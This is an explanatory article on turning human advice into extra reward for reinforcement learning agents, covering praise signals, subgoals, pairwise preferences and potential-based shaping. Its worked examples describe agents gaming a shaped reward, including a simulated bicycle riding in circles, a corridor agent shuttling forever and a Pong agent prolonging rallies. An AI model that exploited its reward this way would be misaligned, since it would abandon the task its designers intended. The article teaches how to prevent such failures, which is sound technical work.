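# Adding human advice to a reinforcement learning agent's reward

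## Why people add advice to a reward, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a factory machine or a simulated robot, and after each action the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent has to discover how to get as much reward as possible over time, without being shown the right actions.

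This often takes very long, and a person at hand may already know something useful, such as that a passage is a dead end or that a robot is better off near the door. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea of using such knowledge to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a system that could learn by being told. The word "advice" has since come to be used loosely. Najar and Chetouani reserve it for teaching signals that a person can give without carrying out the task. These include instructions, praise, blame and preferences, but not demonstrations.

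Perhaps the most obvious way to use advice is to turn it into extra reward. This can speed up learning considerably, but it can also produce an agent that collects the extra reward forever and never does its task. Much of the theory in this area exists because of that failure.

### States, returns and action values

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another; a reward function; and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total that the agent collects from some moment on, with each payment shrunk according to how late it comes:

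return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a corridor has three places in a row: A, B and a goal G. From A the agent can only step right to B. From B it can step left to A or right to G. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task), and every other step gives 0. With a discount of 0.9, an agent in B that steps right has a return of 1. An agent in A that goes straight to G has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its reward comes one step later.

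Most of the relevant algorithms use action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and its action values are written Q*. In the corridor, Q*(B, right) = 1. Stepping left from B gives no reward and moves the agent to A, where the highest expected return is 0.9, so Q*(B, left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that has Q* needs no further planning because it can simply take the action with the highest value, which in B is stepping right.

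### Why rare rewards make learning slow

The agent does not start out knowing Q*, of course. It has to estimate it, and a common method is Q-learning, which corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the agent's new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose all estimates begin at 0 and α is 1. Every update leaves them at 0 until the agent first reaches G. Q(B, right) then becomes 1, but Q(A, right) stays at 0 because the estimates for B were still 0 when the agent last left A. Q(A, right) rises to 0.9 the next time the agent moves right from A.

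The delay hardly matters in a corridor this short. But when rewards are sparse, meaning that nearly every step gives no reward, the agent faces two problems. First, it has to find the reward. An agent that moves at random needs four steps on average to get from A to G, but ten thousand in a corridor a hundred steps long. Second, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit, which is slow because information about the reward spreads back from the goal by only about one state per trip.

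Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), gives an example of both. Her agent had to balance a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars or shifting its weight. At each moment it received the lean of the bicycle, how fast that lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. The only feedback it got was a punishment for falling over. Randløv asks which turn is to blame if the agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and then falls. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

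She attributes part of the slowness to the sparse signal, but she also sees an advantage in it. A trainer only has to say which states are good and which to avoid, without knowing the right action, so an agent can learn to do things that no human knows how to do. Learning this way takes experience, sometimes in enormous amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and went through 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

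### Adding to the reward, replacing it, or going around it

Advice can speed up learning by giving the agent something to learn from before it reaches the goal. Call the reward that the environment gives the task reward, R. A designer turns the person's advice into a number for each state or action, called the advice reward, f. The designer then uses f to make a shaping reward, F, which may be f itself or a corrected version of it. The agent trains on the shaped reward, R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This raises two questions about any F: whether the best policy under R + F is also the best under R, and whether R + F is easier to learn from than R alone. Bahrpeyma finds that theorists have settled the first question for several kinds of shaping reward but have made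 much less progress on the second.

Human input can also replace the task reward, as when a company trains a language model on people's preferences. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model trains on the predicted score. Often the human judgement is the target, or the nearest thing to one, and there is no separate R for the score to supplement. In that case, asking whether training preserved the best policy for the original reward makes no sense unless someone has explicitly linked the two rewards.

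Advice can also influence which action the agent chooses while the agent keeps learning from R as before. For instance, it can rule out some actions or make a suggested one more likely. Najar and Chetouani describe a sequence from the reward to the estimated values, then the policy, then the single decision, and place this kind of advice at the last stage. They use "shaping" for advice that enters at any stage, while most work on rewards uses the word only for advice added to the reward.

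Adding advice to the reward is popular because it requires no change to the learning algorithm, which still receives one number per step, and because the agent still learns from the task reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, once an agent could balance, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set it to ride to a goal a kilometre away while staying upright. A beginner that wobbles for a few metres and falls will never reach such a goal by luck, so they added a reward for driving towards it, but no punishment for driving away.

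The agent rode its bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, far from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm concede, in a passage quoted at length in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent received a reward during the half of each lap when the bicycle was heading more or less towards the goal, and no penalty during the half when it was heading away. Every lap therefore earned a net reward, and the agent could keep circling because a bicycle is quite stable on a circle of the right size.

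Klassen reduces the story to an example with a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every step in the right direction gets an extra 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Going forward and back again therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. The trip to the goal earns a little over 100, but only once, so the agent eventually earns more by going back and forth.

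A year after Randløv's bicycle experiment, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this sort to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward is built from the change in a score attached to each state as the agent moves from one state to the next.

### The same failure in the corridor

Unlike the bicycle, the corridor is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a person says "B is better than A". This is true, because the best return from B is 1 and the best return from A is 0.9. The designer takes the advice literally and gives the agent an extra reward of 0.5 each time it enters B.

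At first the bonus does what the designer hoped. The very first step from A to B now pays something, and Q(A, right) rises at once, without waiting for news from the goal. The trouble comes in B. An agent that starts in A and goes straight to the goal collects 0.5 on entering B and then 1 on entering G, a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that shuttles between A and B for ever enters B on its first step, its third, its fifth and so on, and its return is

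0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63

Stepping right from B still has an action value of 1, but stepping left to stay in the loop now has a value of 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.37. A learning algorithm that works correctly will find the best policy for the reward it trains on, which is to step left every time and earn a task reward of zero.

The agent gains by circling if the bonus, b, is above about 0.21. An extra lap from B to A and back before going on to the goal earns one more bonus, two steps after the first, worth 0.81b. It also delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the value of the goal reward from 0.9 to 0.729, a loss of 0.171. The lap therefore increases the agent's total discounted reward if 0.81b is more than 0.171. If one lap does, so does the next, because the agent is back in B facing the same choice.

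So a bonus of 0.2 would have been safe here. For other discount factors γ, the threshold is (1 − γ²)/γ, which drops to about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. With γ that high, the agent loses little by delaying the goal, so a bonus about a tenth as large is enough to keep it looping. The threshold also depends on the size of the goal reward and on how short a loop the environment allows. A designer who knew all of this about a real task would have little need for the advice.

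The agent would behave the same way if the person had said the opposite, "A is better than B", and the designer had given a reward of 0.5 for each entry to A. The loop would then return 0.45/0.19 = 2.37, against 0.9 for going to the goal, so the agent would still shuttle back and forth. Whether the advice is true or false, the problem comes from how the designer turned it into a reward. The person compared two places, but the designer rewarded the agent every time it arrived at one of them, with no penalty for leaving.

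If the bonus for B instead replaces the task reward, reaching the goal earns no reward and ends the stream of bonuses, so looping earns the most reward however small the bonus. If the advice only steers the choice of action, "B is better than A" becomes a hint not to step left from B. The agent then reaches the goal sooner, and its action values, learned from R alone, keep favouring the right step after the person has left. But an agent that always obeyed the opposite advice, that A is better than B, would turn back at B every time, and for as long as it obeyed, it would never find out that G gives a reward.

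### What a good method would do

According to Behboudian and colleagues, an ideal method for adding advice would accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and make the agent learn faster when the advice is good.

Meeting all three aims is hard, though meeting two is not. A method that accepts any advice and then ignores it meets the first two but is useless. Adding the advice directly to the reward, as in the corridor, meets the first and sometimes the third, but the agent may learn to go in circles, as the bicycle did. Potential-based shaping meets the second and can meet the third, but Behboudian and colleagues point out that a person may find it difficult or impossible to put what they know into that form.

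"Good" has a narrow meaning in the third aim. Behboudian and colleagues call advice good if one would expect it to speed up learning, for example because it rewards actions that are optimal for the task reward more often than other actions. Suppose the person prefers A to B because someone is asleep in B, but the agent's goal is on the far side of B. The person has a decent reason, but the advice is bad in this sense because it keeps the agent from the goal. Calling the advice bad is not a criticism of the person, whose preference may even deserve to outrank the task reward.

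In practice, designers first collect a person's preferences and turn them into numbers. They then add these numbers to the reward in a form that doesn't change which policy is best, and either set their weight or have the agent learn it. Finally, they find out when the advice does harm and check whether the agent followed it.

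## Collecting preferences and turning them into numbers

A learning algorithm needs an advice reward, f, that assigns a number to each state or action. It can't use a statement like "B is better than A", so the designer has to derive the numbers from whatever advice the person can give. People can praise or blame the agent as it acts, recommend actions, name places it should pass through, or pick the better of two pictures or clips. Each kind of advice requires something different from the person and leaves out different information that the designer must supply.

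### Praise and blame

The easiest way for a trainer to give feedback is to watch the agent and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". If the designer used each press directly as a reward of 1 or −1, the reward would stop whenever the trainer looked away. TAMER, the system in Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), instead uses the presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. After each press, it moves the prediction towards the actual signal. It makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, since silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention.

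In a fast task, the agent has already taken more actions by the time the person reacts. Knox and Stone therefore divide each signal among the recent steps, based on how likely each step is to have prompted it. In one of their tasks, a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed the person's reaction time was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

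Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most of the programs that Knox and Stone compared them with had learned nothing by then, though the best program cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

TAMER ignores the task reward and takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Knox and Stone designed it this way because a trainer who calls an action good has already considered its consequences, so the signal is closer to an action value than to a reward. An agent that adds up all its future praise counts the same consequences many times. Knox and Stone later proposed eight ways of combining Ĥ with a task reward, which Najar and Chetouani sort by whether Ĥ changes the reward, the estimated values or the policy.

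*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) adds the feedback to the task reward. A trainer watches recordings of earlier play and marks both states and actions as good or bad, or chooses "not sure" or "skip". A neural network then learns to predict the marks. It has ten output branches for actions and ten for states, and each branch trains on a different random sample of the marks. The action branches estimate the probability that each action is the best. A "good" mark raises the probability of the marked action, while a "bad" mark raises the combined probability of all the other actions without favouring any of them.

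The agent earns an advice reward of 1 for taking the action with the highest average rating across the branches, and another 1 for entering a state that the branches predict is probably good. It earns these only where the branches agree closely enough. Xiao and colleagues multiply the action reward by 0.2 and the state reward by 0.1 before adding them to the task reward. For actions, they measure agreement by the spread of the action numbers, even though the numbering is arbitrary. As a result, if the ten branches split evenly between actions 1 and 2, the prediction passes the threshold used in the main experiments, but it fails if they split evenly between actions 1 and 4.

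The method worked well on Bowling, an Atari game in which the points for knocking down all the pins arrive a turn late. The agent averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, while a standard algorithm without feedback reached 70.5. The trainer gave 500 marks before training began and more every 30 games. Marks on states alone weren't enough for a high score. Xiao and colleagues warn that early in training, when there were few marks, the agent could get stuck in a cycle, as in the corridor problem, so they penalised it for staying almost still.

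### Recommended actions and named subgoals

A person who recommends an action ("in B, step right") has to know which action is correct, which is hard when the agent is a robot arm with seven joints. The simplest way to turn the recommendation into a number, which Najar and Chetouani trace to work from 1992, is to reward the agent for following it. But the person hasn't said how large the reward should be, how much worse the other actions are, or what to do in other states.

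Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, let an optimiser choose the numbers. An expert lists preferred and avoided actions for a few states, and the optimiser looks for a reward function under which

Q(s, preferred action) − Q(s, avoided action) ≥ ζ + δ

The expert sets δ, the minimum margin by which the preferred action must beat the alternatives, and can make it negative for advice that is only a suggestion. The optimiser jointly maximises the extra gap, ζ, and the fit to demonstrations of the task. Kunapuli and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 100 squares, using demonstrations in which the demonstrator moved at random. Recommending an action in nine squares was enough to recover a sensible reward function. The method requires information about where each action can lead and with what probability.

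The same method accepts preferences between states, and Kunapuli and colleagues make a distinction about these that matters for every form of advice. "B is better than A" can mean that the agent can expect more reward in the long run from B, or that B itself should carry a higher reward. In the corridor, only the first is true, because the task reward for entering either place is 0. The designer who gave a reward of 0.5 for each entry to B treated a statement about long-run value as a statement about reward.

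Giving subgoals takes less detail than giving actions, because the person names only a few states on the way to the goal and doesn't need to know how to get from one to the next. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to mark two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms, and half of them chose doorways. Five people typed advice for a robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it. Their instructions were to teach the robot as they would teach their child, because people in a trial run had not known how to begin. All five gave the same two subgoals, reaching the object and then grasping it.

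Okudo and Yamada count the subgoals reached so far, multiply the count by a constant η, and use the result as a potential, so the agent receives extra reward when the count goes up. They also tried a potential that was positive only while the agent stood on a subgoal, so the agent lost its extra reward on the next step. With this potential, the agent needed 175 episodes on average to get its trips below 100 steps in the four rooms, compared with 19 for the running count and 28 with no advice.

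Random subgoals did as well as human ones there, probably because about 65% of randomly chosen states lay on a best route. On the robot task, none of the randomly chosen states did. The arm reached a 60% success rate after 75 rounds of training with human subgoals, 110 without advice, and 175 with random subgoals. The difference between human subgoals and no advice wasn't statistically significant.

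People name the subgoals but don't choose η, and learning was very sensitive to its value. Okudo and Yamada tried values that increased by factors of ten, and the best in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the goal reward. Setting η to 1, equal to the goal reward, made learning worse in the four-rooms task.

### Choosing between two states or clips

A person can often tell which of two postures is better without knowing whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise choices with numerical scores for judgements of visual quality. When people gave scores from 1 to 5, one person's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. People's rankings agreed more when they chose between pairs.

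People can compare two still images or two short clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of one to two seconds, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. Clips were much more informative than single frames, partly because a viewer needs a moment to understand what is happening either way. The predicted preferences were the agent's only reward in these experiments, but the method of turning choices into numbers works equally well for an advice reward.

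### The preference tree

A knockout tournament takes the fewest questions to get an order from pairwise choices, one fewer than the number of states. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022) use one to build a preference tree in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*. They wanted a record of the person's advice to compare with a similar tree for the trained agent, but the preference tree also supplies an advice reward.

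The researchers first sample states, typically at random, and show them to the person as pairs of images. The preferred state in each pair goes through to the next round, until one is left. To set up the tournament, they use a model from noisy sorting theory in which each state is a player, its task reward is the player's strength, and a parameter p allows weaker players to beat stronger ones. They set p high to make the tournament close to random. Otherwise, whoever chose the opening pairs could sometimes arrange for a particular state to win.

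A tournament diagram shows a state again each time it wins a match. The preference tree keeps only the state's highest appearance and places the states it beat directly beneath it. A state's height is the number of matches it won, and each link's weight is the difference in height between the two states it connects.

Scoring starts at the bottom. A state that won nothing scores −r_b, where r_b is a positive constant. For every other state, take each state directly beneath it, add r_e (another positive constant) times the weight of the link, and average the results:

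score(s) = average over c of [score(c) + r_e × weight(s, c)]

The published formula has no brackets, but the weight differs from one link to the next, so it has to go inside the average.

Suppose there are four states, s1 beats s2, s3 beats s4, and s1 beats s3 in the final. The tree has s1 at the top, s2 and s3 beneath it, and s4 beneath s3. The link from s1 to s2 has weight 2, and the other two have weight 1. With both constants set to 1:

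- s2 = s4 = −1
- s3 = −1 + 1 = 0
- s1 = the average of (−1 + 2) and (0 + 1) = 1

Both branches under s1 always give the same number, because each link adds the difference in height. The calculation reduces to r_e times the number of matches won, minus r_b. So s2 and s4 get the same score although the person never compared them, and s2 may well be the person's second choice. In a random draw of four, the two favourites meet in the first round one time in three.

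The agent will mostly visit states that were not in the tournament. Verma and colleagues score these by cosine similarity, a measure that is higher the more alike two states are:

f(s) = min over s′ of similarity(s, s′) × score(s′) × depth(s′)

Here s′ runs over the states in the tree. It is unclear what the minimum selects, and whether the top of the tree has depth 0 or 1. Suppose a new state has a similarity of 0.9 to s1, 0.5 to s3, 0.3 to s4 and 0.2 to s2. Read literally, the formula gives the lowest product, which comes from s4 and is −0.6 if depth starts at 0 or −0.9 if it starts at 1. A state almost identical to the favourite then gets a penalty. If the minimum is meant to select the most similar state in the tree, the result is 0 or 0.9.

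Only the last of these four readings rewards the agent for being somewhere the person likes, so a designer using the method should probably adopt that reading. Even then, the depth factor is odd. It sensibly puts s4, which lost to a state that itself lost, below s2, but in a tournament of eight, multiplying by depth makes the winner (score 2 at depth 1) equal to the beaten finalist (score 1 at depth 2).

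### The Bradley–Terry model

A knockout asks about each pair once and treats every answer as final. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions. It gives each option a score x and assumes that a person prefers i to j with probability

P = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_i) + e^(x_j))

Rearranging gives the gap between the scores:

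x_i − x_j = ln(P / (1 − P))

If a person prefers B to A 75% of the time, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A 50% rate gives a gap of 0, and 90% gives 2.20.

With thousands of states, nobody can ask people about every pair repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues train a neural network to predict a reward for every step, add up the predictions over each clip to get its x, and adjust the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes get even easy questions wrong. Under that assumption, a 75% preference rate implies a gap of ln 3.5, or 1.25, which is 14% larger than the gap without it.

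### What the scores leave out

The gap reflects only how consistently the person chooses, so a gap of 1.10 doesn't mean that B is worth 1.10 more than A and can't simply be added to a task reward of 1. Someone comparing two routes, one visibly shorter, may pick the shorter one 99% of the time, which gives a gap of 4.60. The same person may struggle to tell from a clip which of two robots hands over a knife more safely and choose correctly 60% of the time, which gives a gap of only 0.41, even though they may care far more about the knife. If a person always gives the same answer, no finite gap is large enough to fit their choices exactly, and the fitted score depends on when the designer stops the training or how strongly the designer penalises large numbers.

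In the corridor, an extra reward of 1.10 for entering B is about five times the bonus at which the agent starts to circle. Dividing all the scores by ten would reduce it to a safe 0.11 without changing their order, and the person's choices give no reason to prefer either scale.

Asking people whether one option is "slightly" or "much" better doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a stronger answer may mean a larger difference in reward, or only one that is large compared with the noise in people's judgements. The data doesn't show the true difference or the noise.

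Comparisons don't fix a zero point either. If the designer adds 0.2 to every score, the gaps between scores and the predicted choices stay the same. But if an agent receives these scores as rewards at each step, the change can alter which policy is best. Suppose the corridor agent gets an extra 0.2 for every step. Stepping from B to the goal now returns 1.2, but walking back and forth forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Subtracting a constant can be just as bad. If a cyclist agent loses 1 for falling and 0.2 for every step, with the same discount, falling at once returns −1.2 and riding forever returns −2, so the best policy is to fall.

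The problem disappears when every episode has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, but they did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. They also shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, since the choices don't determine this constant.

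Other designers tie the scale to the task reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, fit Bradley–Terry scores to choices between images, squash them into the range 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, and multiply by 0.9 so that the result stays below the goal reward of 1. They use the result as a potential and set it to 0 in states that end the episode. This is a sensible convention, but the potential still depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point. Scores of 0.55 and −0.55 fit the person's choices as well as scores of 3.55 and 2.45, but the first pair gives potentials 0.24 apart and the second gives potentials less than 0.05 apart.

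### How many comparisons it takes

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. Spreading the comparisons throughout training helped. When they were all collected at the start, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

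Many experiments replace the person with a program that always prefers the option with the higher task reward. In *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) gave their agents 1,000 such answers on two image-based tasks and 10,000 on a third. People's answers are less useful than the program's. On most of the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers.

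One way to ask people fewer questions is to start from the designer's rough reward and learn only a correction to it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests this on a simulated robot that opens a window. With 400 comparisons from five volunteers, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained by PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the reward from scratch. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward on the screen, which may have influenced their answers.

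Another approach is to ask only the most informative questions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chooses questions in batches, so that several people can answer at once, and proves limits on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of answers needed, which depends on how hard the problem is.

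Such methods don't always help with real people. Christiano and colleagues asked about the clips on which their models' predictions differed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than asking random questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the same result on two tasks with answers from a crowd, and suggests that the crowd contained groups with different preferences. A model of a single person can't represent those differences, however well one chooses the questions.

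For tournaments, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends asking people to pick the best of a larger set when their answers are scarce, and using smaller sets when an AI model can answer cheaply. A knockout among 16 states takes 15 comparisons over four rounds. The paper gives log₂ N as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of N, but this is the number of rounds.

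### How reliable the answers are

Recent measurements of reliability mostly come from people judging text written by language models, so they are only a rough guide to judgements about robots or games. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". If a person picks their favoured side with the same probability in every pair and answers independently each time, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two sides' scores.

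Different people agree with each other even less. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two screened experts who could also call a tie, and finds that the experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the correlation between annotators was 0.69 when they rated how similar two texts were in form, but only 0.45 when they rated similarity in meaning. The same annotators were highly consistent with themselves, so at least some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. Averaging their answers might give the agent a preference that none of them holds.

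*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied on similar questions about harm. It found a continuous range with no separate group of bad annotators, so a designer can't fix the problem by dismissing a few careless people.

AI models are cheaper than people and do almost as well on questions about what is visible in an image. In *R^3* (2026), three models scored a robot's answers about a scene and agreed with the majority vote of three people on 90 to 93 items out of 100. Individual people agreed with it on 94.7, but that figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. *PRIMT* (2025) finds that a vision-language model chooses between two robot movements more accurately when the movements look more different. Training a model for the task also helps. In judging which of two attempts was better, the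 specialised robot model in *Robometer* (2026) improved accuracy by 27.0% over a general model that saw only the last frame of each recording.

A model can also generate preference labels from a small number of labelled comparisons. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, and between 67.0% and 98.8% of its generated labels were correct, depending on the task. A designer with no task reward to check the labels against might not know how accurate they are.

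AI models do much worse as stand-ins for a particular person's taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with notes about the user correctly predicted the user's clear preferences 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on other people's choices reached 72.8%.

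## Expressing advice as a potential so that the best policy stays the same

The corridor agent went in circles because the designer paid it for arriving at B and charged it nothing for leaving. Potential-based shaping adds the charge. The designer gives each state a score, called its potential and written Φ, and the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns the discounted score of the place it reaches and pays back the score of the place it leaves.

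The potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0 again expresses "B is better than A". Stepping from A to B now adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and leaving B in either direction subtracts 0.5. A lap from A to B and back returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so an agent that circles forever gains nothing. The direct route to the goal returns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without advice.

Larger scores don't change the best policy either. With Φ(B) = 3, the direct route still returns 2.7 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 0.9, whereas the plain bonus for entering B made circling better than going to the goal once it exceeded about 0.21. The best policy also stays the same if the advice favors A instead. With Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0, an agent starting in A gets −0.5 for circling forever and 0.4 for going to the goal, a difference of 0.9, as before.

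### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works for any potential and any environment: a policy is optimal for the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the task reward. To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with every later state, and after N steps only the two ends remain:

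shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent runs forever, the discount γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows. The shaped return then equals the task return minus Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. This holds for every path, so it also holds on average when the environment or the policy is random.

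Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, including the suboptimal ones. This is useful because training often stops before the agent has found the optimum. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates the result for action values, giving Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as the optimal values under the shaped reward. In B, the value of stepping right falls from 1 to 0.5 and the value of stepping left falls from 0.81 to 0.31, so the gap between them remains 0.19.

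Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof by counting how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Apart from the start, it can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, so these gains and losses cancel, and the total is minus the average potential of the starting states.

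This cancellation requires the γ in the formula. Suppose the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, with Φ(B) = 3. Each lap from A then earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, because the penalty for leaving B comes one step after the bonus for entering it and is discounted. Circling forever returns 0.3/0.19 = 1.58, more than the 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2 from going to the goal.

### What "necessary" means

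Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there is some environment with the same states and actions in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal. That environment may have different transition probabilities and a different task reward from the designer's, so the converse doesn't imply that the shaping reward does any harm in the designer's own environment.

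For example, the plain bonus of 0.2 for entering B isn't potential-based, but it was safe in the corridor, where the reward for reaching the goal is 1. If that reward is 0.5 instead, circling returns 0.2/0.19 = 1.05 and going to the goal returns only 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. A designer who doesn't know the goal's reward therefore can't rely on the bonus.

The proof constructs an environment of this kind. If F is not potential-based, one can set up two routes with the same start and end states whose total shaping rewards differ by an amount that no potential could produce. One then chooses task rewards that make the route F penalizes slightly better, but by less than the penalty. Grześ points out that the published proofs all rely on such handmade cases.

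For a single known task, many reward changes besides adding a potential also preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set. But a designer needs to know a good deal about the task to use these other changes, whereas a potential preserves the optimal policies even if the designer doesn't know whether the advice is right.

### States that end the episode

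When an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the agent finished. Grześ shows that this can change the best policy.

Suppose there is a dead end, T, next to B. Entering T gives no reward and ends the episode, but the person has rated it highly, so Φ(T) = 2. Stepping from B to T gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, while stepping to the goal gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The best policy is now to enter the dead end, because T's score is added when the agent enters and the episode ends before it can be subtracted.

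Setting Φ to 0 in every state that ends an episode, whatever the person thinks of that state, fixes this. Stepping into T then gives a reward of −0.5 and stepping into the goal gives 0.5, a difference of 1, as in the task reward. In Grześ's example of what happens without this fix, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent prefers the ending with reward 0 whenever the discount is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every discount in use is.

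Giving no shaping reward on the last step only moves the problem one state back, as explained by Grześ, who had proposed this fix in earlier work. Suppose the agent can also step from A into a side room rated 2, whose only exit leads to T. Without shaping on the last step, the trip through the side room returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35 from the trip to the goal.

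A time limit may also end an episode, for example after 500 steps. If the learning algorithm treats this cut-off as a real ending with no further reward, the state in which the episode stops must have a potential of 0 for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Some algorithms instead add their own estimate of what the agent would have earned after the cut-off. With these, the final state should keep its usual potential, because an estimate learned from shaped rewards already has that potential subtracted.

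### Shaping as a choice of starting values

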